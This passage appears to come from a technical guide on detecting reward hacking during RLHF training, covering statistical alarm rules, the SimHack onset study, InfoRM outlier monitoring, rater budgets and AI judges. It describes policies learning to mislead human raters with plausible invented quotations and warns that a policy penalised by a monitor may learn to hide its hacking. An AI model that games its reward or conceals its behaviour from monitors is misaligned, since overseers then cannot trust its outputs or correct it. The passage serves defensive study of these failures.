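The simplest alarm is a fixed threshold. Suppose the share of wrong but approved outputs starts at 15%, measured precisely with extra ratings, and each later measurement has a standard error of 2 points. A threshold 1.64 standard errors above the start, or about 18.3%, gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at each measurement. Over ten independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

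Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of looks keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the errors at different checkpoints are related. Each of the ten looks gets 0.5%, which puts the threshold 2.58 standard errors above the start, at about 20.2%. The evaluator has to count every look, including any at extra checkpoints added because a curve seemed suspicious.

A fixed threshold can miss a small but lasting rise, because it treats each checkpoint separately. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for quality control, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021), an international standard, covers its use with both measurements and counts. The version for detecting increases, as given in SAS's *XCHART Statement*, is

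$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

where $z_t$ is the distance of the current measurement from its expected value, in standard errors. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps small random deviations from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting it to half the shift that the chart should detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard error.

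Here is an invented run with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$.

| Checkpoint | Wrong and approved | $z_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 17% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 19% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 18% | 1.5 | 4.5 |

At checkpoint 5, the share is 19%, which is 4 points, or two standard errors, above the expected 15%, so the sum becomes max(0, 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.5) = 3.5. The next update takes the sum to 4.5 and sets off the alarm. The share never reaches the fixed threshold of 20.2% and never rises twice in a row, so neither of the simpler rules would have raised an alarm. If the share suddenly jumped to 21%, though, the fixed threshold would raise the alarm immediately, while the chart would need a second checkpoint.

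With these settings, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 340 checkpoints on average, according to a standard approximation, which means about a 3% chance of one in a run of ten checkpoints. It takes about eight checkpoints on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard error, and about three to detect a shift of two standard errors. A short run with few ratings can therefore end before the chart detects a modest problem.

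The chart is also sensitive to errors in the starting value. If the true starting share is 16% and the evaluator uses 15%, later measurements will average half a standard error above the starting value even if the share hasn't changed. False alarms then occur about every 27 checkpoints instead of every 340.

### A test that allows any number of looks

Some evaluators don't want to fix the number of looks in advance. They can use a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for industrial inspection. It compares two hypotheses after every new verdict. Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong outputs at the start, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 45%. The evidence ratio $L$ starts at 1. With $a$ approvals and $r$ rejections among the new wrong outputs, the update is

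$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} \cdot \left(\frac{0.45}{0.30}\right)^{a} \left(\frac{0.55}{0.70}\right)^{r}.$$

Each approval multiplies the ratio $L$ by 1.5, and each rejection multiplies it by about 0.79. If raters approve 20 of 50 wrong outputs at one checkpoint, $L$ becomes 2.4. If they approve 23 of 50 at the next, $L$ rises to 40.

If the true rate is still 30% or lower, $L$ does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An evaluator who sets the alarm at 20 can therefore check $L$ after every verdict without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

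This guarantee holds only if each verdict is new evidence. If the policy gives nearly the same wrong answer to the same prompt at five checkpoints, the five approvals provide little more evidence than one. The evaluator therefore needs new prompts at each checkpoint or a test designed for repeated measurements.

The starting rate may also be the wrong baseline. In the earlier example of the composition problem, the false-positive rate rose from 30% to 42% only because easy errors disappeared. The test would eventually raise an alarm in that run because the rate had risen, even though the remaining errors would be no harder to spot than before. Using the highest rate that such a change could plausibly cause as the baseline, instead of 30%, would prevent this, but the test would take longer to detect a real problem.

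The test is also slow when approval of wrong outputs rises late in training, because a long period at the usual rate pushes $L$ far below 1. If $L$ is 1 when the rise begins, the test needs about 60 wrong outputs on average to detect a rise to 45%. If the rise follows 200 wrong outputs at the usual 30% approval, the test needs about 250 wrong outputs after the rise begins. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its sum cannot fall below zero.

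| Rule | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Sudden jumps | Misses small, lasting rises |
| Two declines in a row | Large, steady declines | Frequent false alarms on flat curves |
| Cumulative-sum chart | Small, lasting rises that may start late | Errors in the starting value |
| Sequential test | An unknown number of looks | Slow after a long healthy period |

A cumulative-sum chart and a high fixed threshold, used together, are a reasonable default for a run with human raters and about ten planned checkpoints. Using both means splitting the acceptable chance of a false alarm between them.

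### Why a stopping step does not carry over

The experiments in *SimHack* (October 2026) suggest that a developer who has seen hacking begin at step 300 can't safely plan to stop the next run at step 250, even with the same training recipe.

The study covers 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, using 33 recipes and two small models. The tasks had deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described run_tests() as the function that would check the program but omitted its code, so the model could write an easy version of its own. In the other, the model could memorize the answers to the visible examples. Onset here is the step at which half of the sampled outputs are hacks.

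Eight recipes had ten runs each, which were repeatedly split into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the worst recipe. A single earlier run would normally be an even poorer guide to onset than the median of five.

Small changes to the training recipe also affected when onset occurred. Sampling more answers per prompt tended to make onset earlier, probably because the model found rare exploits sooner. Putting easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Four orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones.

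The simulator tracks the probability that a language model will give a correct, hacked or other answer to each prompt, without training the model itself. It learns from real runs how a reward for one answer changes these probabilities for all prompts. After learning from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%.

Both averages include a recipe with zero error, probably because none of its runs reached onset before training ended. Without that recipe, the average error is about 13% for the simulator and 27% for the five real runs. The simulator is still more accurate, but it needs automatic labels for hacking and other runs on the same set of prompts. Nobody has shown that the simulator can predict when human raters will start to approve more wrong answers.

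Earlier runs are more useful for deciding when to check for hacking than when to stop training. *SimHack* also predicts the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack. An evaluator could start testing more often well before that step.

A limit of 20% on wrong but approved outputs may suit one task and group of raters but be too strict or too loose for another. A limit set as a number of standard errors above the run's starting value carries over better, provided that the evaluator measures both the standard error and the starting value again for each new run. It also helps to test a proposed rule on several past runs, including healthy ones, because a threshold chosen to catch one bad run could still raise many false alarms.

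### A trigger that needs no labels

Human ratings and gold labels are too slow to collect at every step, so an automatic signal could help decide when to collect them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) take such a signal from inside a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the reward from them. It is trained with a penalty for keeping information that does not help predict people's preferences.

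The researchers first record these lists for responses from the model before reinforcement learning. They then measure how unusual each new response $s$ is by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the original lists and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. A difference counts for more in a direction where the original responses varied little. If fewer than 1% of the original responses should be that far from the average, the new response is an outlier.

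During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and later rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used this share to decide when to stop training Llama 2. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy substantially better than one trained without early stopping, and better than one trained with a KL penalty. In describing this test, they do not say what share of outliers triggered the stop.

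Miao and colleagues identified hacked responses by using GPT-4 to check for repetition, excessive caution and going off topic. One policy, for example, refused to explain how to put out food for wild deer. Raters would notice such faults. A wrong answer with a plausible invented quotation may look much like an ordinary answer, and the experiments do not show that it would be an outlier. An unusual response may also be better than the old ones.

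The method works only with a reward model like InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to hacking. A developer can still train the policy against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did in some of their tests. A rising share of outliers is a good reason to have raters look at a checkpoint early, but a low share is weak evidence that the run is sound.

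### What to do after an alarm

The first response to an alarm should usually be to test for the problem again on new prompts with new raters. They should judge outputs from both the starting model and the suspect checkpoint, because either original measurement could have been off by chance. If the alarm has a 20% chance of going off in a healthy run and the second test has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming the problem, the chance of both is about 1%. The second test will also miss some real problems. If each stage detects 90% of them, both together detect about 81%.

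Training can continue during this check if the program keeps saving checkpoints, since the developer can discard the later ones. The developer should also use the check to rule out missing inputs like those in Wen and colleagues' story task.

If the problem is real, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. A cumulative-sum chart roughly indicates which one, since the change probably began soon after the sum was last at zero. In the table above, that was at the start of the run, so none of the six checkpoints is clearly safe. The two-decline rule points to the checkpoint just before the declines, but only for the score it is applied to, and the checkpoint with the highest approval could be one of the worst to return to.

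Returning to an earlier checkpoint does not fix the reward model. If training resumes with the same reward, the policy will probably learn the exploit again, perhaps at a different step, so the developer needs to find out what the reward model scores too highly and correct the scoring. It is best to resume from a checkpoint where the exploit was still rare, because reinforcement learning can quickly amplify a common habit if the repaired reward still favors it slightly.

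*SimHack* offers some help with finding the source by ranking training prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one spreads to other prompts. In the task with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common at first and obvious memorized answers were much rarer, but memorized answers eventually dominated. Removing the prompts with the most failures could therefore miss the ones from which hacks spread most. The paper also cites an August 2026 Anthropic report that reward hacks had begun to outpace the ability to filter or fix them, so a repair may not be quick.

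Another response is to give raters more time or a tool for searching the story, which could help them catch invented quotations. This makes approval more informative and may prevent harm when people use the model, but it doesn't change what the policy learns unless the new judgments also go into the reward. Raters must also re-judge some of the starting model's outputs under the new conditions, or the approval curve will drop for a reason unrelated to training.

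A developer can also stop a run that has not triggered an alarm. If correctness has not improved by more than the noise over several checkpoints, further training may only add risk, as in Run C. The developer should decide in advance how many checkpoints to wait, because correctness can look flat for a while when a policy is improving slowly.

### Keeping the measure from becoming a target

Gold labels are useful because the policy has had no chance to adapt to them, but developers can lose this advantage even if they never use the labels in the reward.

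Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on the gold set tends to overstate how often that checkpoint is correct. If ten checkpoints are all truly 70% correct and each is tested on a separate set of 300 questions, the best of them will appear to be about 74% correct on average. The problem grows when a developer changes the reward after each alarm, trains again and keeps whichever version does best on the same questions. After many rounds, the developer has selected a model that suits those particular questions, even though the model was never trained on them.

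Developers contaminate the test more directly when they add the prompts that revealed a problem to the training data. The policy may then learn to answer those prompts correctly while still misleading raters on others. Developers should write new training examples that target the same fault and remove the original prompts from the test.

Splitting the gold set into three parts before training limits the damage from reusing it. The evaluator can use one part for the regular curves, another to confirm alarms, and the third only once, to measure the checkpoint that the developer finally chooses. The confirmation part also becomes less reliable with repeated use, so a long project needs a supply of new questions.

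Training on the alarm, by subtracting the warning signal from the reward, is riskier but can work. Miao and colleagues penalized responses for their distance from the original ones, and the resulting policies did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4. The share of outliers depends on the same distance, so a low share after such training partly reflects the penalty's direct effect on that distance. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence because the penalty did not use GPT-4's judgments.

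*SimHack* warns of a worse outcome, in which a policy rewarded for avoiding a monitor learns to hide its hacking. If a developer adds a warning signal to the reward, the evaluator needs a different signal for the alarm, preferably one based on gold labels and raters not used in training.

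## What the evaluation costs and how to make it cheaper

Human verdicts usually account for most of the cost of comparing checkpoints. The evaluator also has to generate outputs, obtain gold labels, recruit and train raters, and perhaps delay the training run while the raters work.

Generating outputs is the cheapest part of the evaluation. In the example used below, ten checkpoints each answer 784 prompts, producing 7,840 outputs. At 500 tokens each, that is about 4 million tokens, a small amount compared with the training run.

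Gold labels take almost no work if an answer key or a set of unit tests already exists. Otherwise, the amount of work depends on the task. A story question needs only one label, which can be reused for every checkpoint, but each new proof the policy writes needs its own. At the pace of the undergraduates in *ProofVerifier*, labeling 7,840 proofs would take more than 800 hours.

Recruitment adds a modest amount to the cost. Wen and colleagues screened 45 people for the story questions and 20 for programming, giving each person ten practice items. If these were paid at the top rates for real verdicts, they would cost $1,350 for stories and $1,800 for programming.

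If training stops while people rate programs, the delay can cost more than any of these. With 784 programs per checkpoint and ten minutes per program, ten raters need about 13 hours each, or nearly two working days. Pausing at all ten checkpoints would add almost four weeks to a run that might otherwise take three days. Letting training continue is usually better, even though an alarm will come late.

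### How many verdicts a comparison needs

The number of verdicts depends on the smallest change that the evaluator wants to detect. To compare two checkpoints with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed at each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal curve. The first is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. When both rates are near 50%, each product $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25, so detecting a 10-point change requires 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 392 verdicts per checkpoint. Detecting a change half as large requires four times as many.

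The false-positive rate costs more to measure because only incorrect outputs count toward it.

| Change to detect | Verdicts that count, per checkpoint | Outputs to rate if half are wrong | Outputs to rate if a fifth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 196 | 490 |
| 10 points | 392 | 784 | 1,960 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,140 | 7,850 |

The evaluation therefore gets more expensive as the policy improves. Starting from a false-positive rate of 30% instead of 50% reduces the required sample size only from 392 to about 353. Splitting the 5% false-alarm rate over ten looks raises it from 392 to about 666.

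By this formula, Wen and colleagues could reliably detect a change of about 12.5 points in approval with their 250 questions. They calculated false-positive rates from about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, enough to detect a change of about 20 points. The increases they found were 18 to 24 points, so the test was large enough to compare the model before and after training when the effects were big. It would be too small to find the checkpoint at which a 5-point rise began.

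### When verdicts are not independent

The formula assumes that every verdict is independent of the others. Verdicts from one rater tend to be alike because some people are more lenient than others, and questions about one story tend to be hard or easy together. If verdicts come in groups of $m$ and any two in a group have correlation $\rho$, the evaluator needs more of them by a factor of roughly

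$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

If 28 raters each judge 28 of a checkpoint's 784 outputs, and verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + (28 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.35. The 784 verdicts then give about as much information as 334 independent ones.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how related questions affect the standard error in tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large after accounting for the grouping, so its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by just 10%. Because the effect varies this much between tests, the evaluator has to measure it for each task. The library *evalci* (2026) does this by resampling whole groups instead of single verdicts.

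If the same 28 people judge equal numbers of outputs from both checkpoints, much of the penalty disappears because their leniency cancels out of the comparison. The full penalty applies if each checkpoint has its own raters.

Reusing prompts across checkpoints saves verdicts in the same way. A hard question is usually hard at both checkpoints, so the difference between the two verdicts on it varies less than the verdicts themselves. If the paired verdicts have correlation $r$, the evaluator needs $392(1-r)$ prompts instead of 392, which is about 275 at $r = 0.3$ and 196 at $r = 0.5$. (Miller's own example with a correlation of 0.5 gives a saving of one third, but the formula beside it gives one half.)

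Collecting several answers to each prompt helps less than adding prompts. Miller calculates that, in an example where difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer per question reduces the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. Repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance in that example. Extra answers are worthwhile for measuring correctness automatically, when they cost little, but rater time is better spent on new prompts. Miller also advises against making outputs less random just to reduce noise. That changes the model's behavior, and in one example it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers cannot remove.

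### A budget for ten checkpoints

Take ten checkpoints with 784 outputs each, half of them wrong, and Wen and colleagues' pay and time limits.

| | Stories | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 7,840 | 7,840 |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Rater time | 392 hours | 1,307 hours |
| Top rate per verdict | $3 | $9 |
| Cost at the top rate | $23,520 | $70,560 |

The actual bill would be lower because only correct verdicts earn the top rate. Raters misjudged 41% to 59% of the outputs about stories, so the average payment would be $2.12 to $2.39 per verdict and the total roughly $16,600 to $18,700. Programming raters earned $9 only for a correct verdict given with full confidence. With 75% confidence, they earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. If 60% of verdicts are right and raters are fully confident half the time, the average is $4.50 and the total about $35,000.

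Wen and colleagues report 150 hours of human study for their whole project. The story budget is 2.6 times that, and the programming budget is almost nine times. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments with a limit of 45 seconds each, so their main experiment took at most about 200 hours. At 45 seconds each, the 7,840 verdicts here would take 98 hours. Short time limits save a lot of money, but they also change what approval means, because it then reflects only what raters could judge in that time.

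Finding enough raters for programming may be harder than paying them. Ten raters would each have to work about 131 hours. If each works at most 20 hours, the evaluator needs about 65 raters, and has to recruit about 130 candidates if half fail the screening.

Stopping bad runs early recovers some of the money. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, evaluating after every 15% of training saved 9.9% of computing time. At that rate, a run would have to cost about $238,000 for the savings to cover $23,520 of rating. Their stopping rule needs only a falling evaluation score, which an automatic correctness curve can provide for much less money. The reason to pay raters is to find out whether people can still recognize wrong outputs.

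### Rating fewer outputs

The evaluator can save every checkpoint but have people judge only the first, the last and one or two between. If something looks wrong, further ratings can narrow down when it began. If there are seven unrated checkpoints between two rated ones, judging the middle one, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, locates the change in three steps. This works only if the change lasts once it has begun and each step has enough ratings. If each step has an 80% chance of detecting the change and all three must detect it, the search succeeds about half the time.

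Adding ratings after a warning also biases the curve. If the evaluator collects a second batch only at checkpoints where the first shows high approval of wrong answers, then pools the two, the second batch tends to correct rates that were high by chance but not those that were low by chance. The pooled curve is therefore too low on average. The evaluator can avoid this by using the first batch only to choose checkpoints and the second to estimate the rates there. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most methods for combining human and AI verdicts assume that the choice of items does not depend on earlier results, though some recent ones relax that assumption.

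Another option is to store outputs from every checkpoint and have people judge them all after training. Storage costs very little, and raters can see the checkpoints in random order in one session, which keeps drift in their standards from skewing the comparison. The results arrive too late to stop the run, but that matters little for research or when the developer only wants to choose which checkpoint to keep.

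The largest saving in measuring the false-positive rate comes from showing raters a higher proportion of wrong outputs than the policy produces. If a fifth of outputs are wrong, raters must judge a random sample of 1,960 to cover 392 wrong ones. If gold labels are automatic, the evaluator can generate and label 1,960 outputs, then show raters only the 392 wrong ones and 392 of the correct ones. At $3 per verdict, this cuts the cost per checkpoint from $5,880 to $2,352.

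After reweighting, these verdicts also measure overall approval with little loss of precision. If raters approve 90% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the standard error of approval is about 1.4 points, the same as for 784 outputs drawn at random. The method risks making raters more suspicious. It is also of little use when experts have to produce the gold labels, because labeling 1,960 outputs to find 392 wrong ones could cost more than paying the raters.

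### AI judges instead of raters

*JudgeLM* (2023) put the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about $4,000, or 4 cents each. At that 2023 price, 7,840 judgments would cost about $314, a seventy-fifth of what they would cost at the top rate for stories.

On ordinary outputs, good AI judges agree well with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 and found that 27 agreed with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another. But a judge's scores can be distorted even when agreement is high. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business decisions, the AI judge's scores correlated strongly with human scores, but it overrated the best models and underrated the worst. A judge like that would make the checkpoint curve too steep and training look more successful than it was. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite tendency,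 in which AI judges avoid extreme ratings, so the direction of the distortion is hard to predict.

A model judge that stands in for human raters has to make the same mistakes they do. Given the whole story, a strong model can detect an invented quotation in seconds, while a person with three minutes may never notice it. The judge's approval curve would then stay close to the correctness curve even as people were increasingly misled. A more accurate judge can therefore be a worse substitute for a hurried rater, although it may be a better source of gold labels. Giving the judge only part of the story might make its verdicts more like a rater's, but the evaluator would have to check them against those of real people.

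No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have tested whether the same wrong outputs from successive checkpoints fool both people and AI judges. The nearest evidence, from finished models, suggests that AI judges share more errors with one another than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models specialized for judging. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors, so sending only the doubtful cases to the more expensive language models gained little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one cause, which is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer itself. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's company.

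Adding more AI judges does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Dividing ten by the factor for grouped verdicts gives the same result, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. If that correlation held, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

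There is some older evidence that people and AI judges share weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues found that wrong solutions that were harder for small AI verifiers to detect were also harder for people to detect, but this result comes from their flawed pilot. Two AI judges can also disagree about the direction of change during training. In Abahana's most aggressive setting, scores from a Claude judge and an OpenAI judge moved in opposite directions on 24 of 256 prompt-level changes. Some of these disagreements must be noise, since each judge scored each output once, but they are a reason not to rely on a single judge for a trend.

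### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses an AI judge without trusting it. The judge scores a large set of outputs, people score a small random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. Let $f$ be 1 if the AI judge approves an output and $Y$ be 1 if a rater does. With $N$ outputs that only the AI judges and $n$ that both judge, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate human approval as

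$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big),$$

with a 95% confidence interval of

$$\hat A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

The first variance measures how inconsistently the judge departs from the raters, and the second how much its verdicts vary.

Suppose the AI judge approves 72% of 5,000 outputs from one checkpoint. People judge another 200, with these invented results.

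| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge approves | 110 | 30 |
| AI judge rejects | 10 | 50 |

In the sample of 200 with human verdicts, the AI judge approves 70% and raters approve 60%, so the judge overestimates human approval by 10 points. Subtracting that from the judge's 72% approval rate across all 5,000 AI verdicts gives an estimate of 62%, give or take 6.2 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 60%, give or take 6.8 points. Adding the 5,000 AI verdicts therefore improves precision only about as much as collecting 42 more human verdicts would.

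With a poor judge, the method can do worse than human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat A = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{large}} - \bar f_{\text{small}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the raters' approval rate, and the bracket is the judge's approval rate in the large set minus its rate in the small one. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 61%, plus or minus 5.6 points. The 200 rater verdicts then give the same precision as about 295 would without the judge.

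An AI judge can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by at most the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, two raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63. An AI judge that correlated equally well with a rater would therefore reduce the number by at most 40%. The reduction is probably smaller when estimating the false-positive rate, because judges and raters agree partly by recognizing correct outputs, and the false-positive rate is measured only on wrong ones.

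Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a far larger saving. They compared five systems on 4,961 prompts, using cheap labels for every response and expensive labels for 5% of the prompts. They ranked 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of using expensive labels for everything. However, the expensive labels came from GPT-5, not from people, and ranking clearly different systems is easier than measuring a change of a few points. The fourteenfold saving also appears to assume that expensive labels from one system serve for all five. An expensive label cost 16 times as much as a cheap one. If a cheap label costs one unit, full labeling costs 5 × 16 = 80 units per prompt, and the shared design costs 5 + 0.05 × 16 = 5.8. If every system needed its own 5%, the saving would be about ninefold.

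### Why a correction goes out of date

Sharing labels across checkpoints of one policy can bias the estimates, even when the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because reinforcement learning changes the outputs and the judge's error can change with them. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 10-point correction from the example, and by a later checkpoint the policy has learned to invent quotations. The AI judge detects many of them and approves 60% of outputs, while people are often fooled and approve 72%. The old correction lowers the judge's 60% to an estimate of 50%, so estimated approval has fallen by 12 points while human approval has risen by 10.

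Landesberg and Narayan saw a correction fail in this way even though the prompts were the same. The correction, which they fitted to their base system, worked for a near copy, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. For a system designed to be unhelpful, its scores were 0.31 too high, a large error compared with the paper's example score of 0.72. They recommend checking the correction against a few expensive labels from each new system.

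Such a check needs few human verdicts to find large failures. With the disagreement rates in the example, detecting a 30-point shift takes about 17 verdicts, but detecting a 10-point shift takes about 150, even if the old correction was exact. An evaluator who has to collect that many might as well fit a new correction.

Other shortcuts are less reliable. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) moved judge corrections between tasks 1,176 times and tested whether a change in the judge's accuracy predicted failure. The correlation was 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero. It fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

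Fiedler shows why *PPI++* does not avoid the problem. If it uses labels collected for another model, only one weight removes the bias, and with that weight *PPI++* becomes the older correction, which divides by the difference between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. In Fiedler's mathematics test, two models were almost exactly tied, as neighboring checkpoints often are, and the judge's error rates looked similar for both. The shared correction still put one model 8.9 points behind the other, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. *PPI++* with separate labels for each model put the same model 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included a tie.

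### What $10,000 would buy

At $3 per verdict, $10,000 pays for about 3,300 verdicts on story questions. A reasonable plan is to measure correctness automatically at every saved checkpoint and collect human verdicts at three of them. The starting model gets 800 verdicts because every later comparison depends on it, and a middle checkpoint and the last one get 600 each. Half of the outputs rated at each of the three are wrong. This costs $6,000 and can detect a rise of about 11 percentage points in the false-positive rate, or a somewhat smaller rise if the checkpoints share the same prompts and the raters are balanced across them. The remaining 1,300 verdicts are enough to check two more checkpoints if one of the curves looks wrong. An AI judge can also score all the outputs, provided that any correction to its scores uses human verdicts from the same checkpoint.
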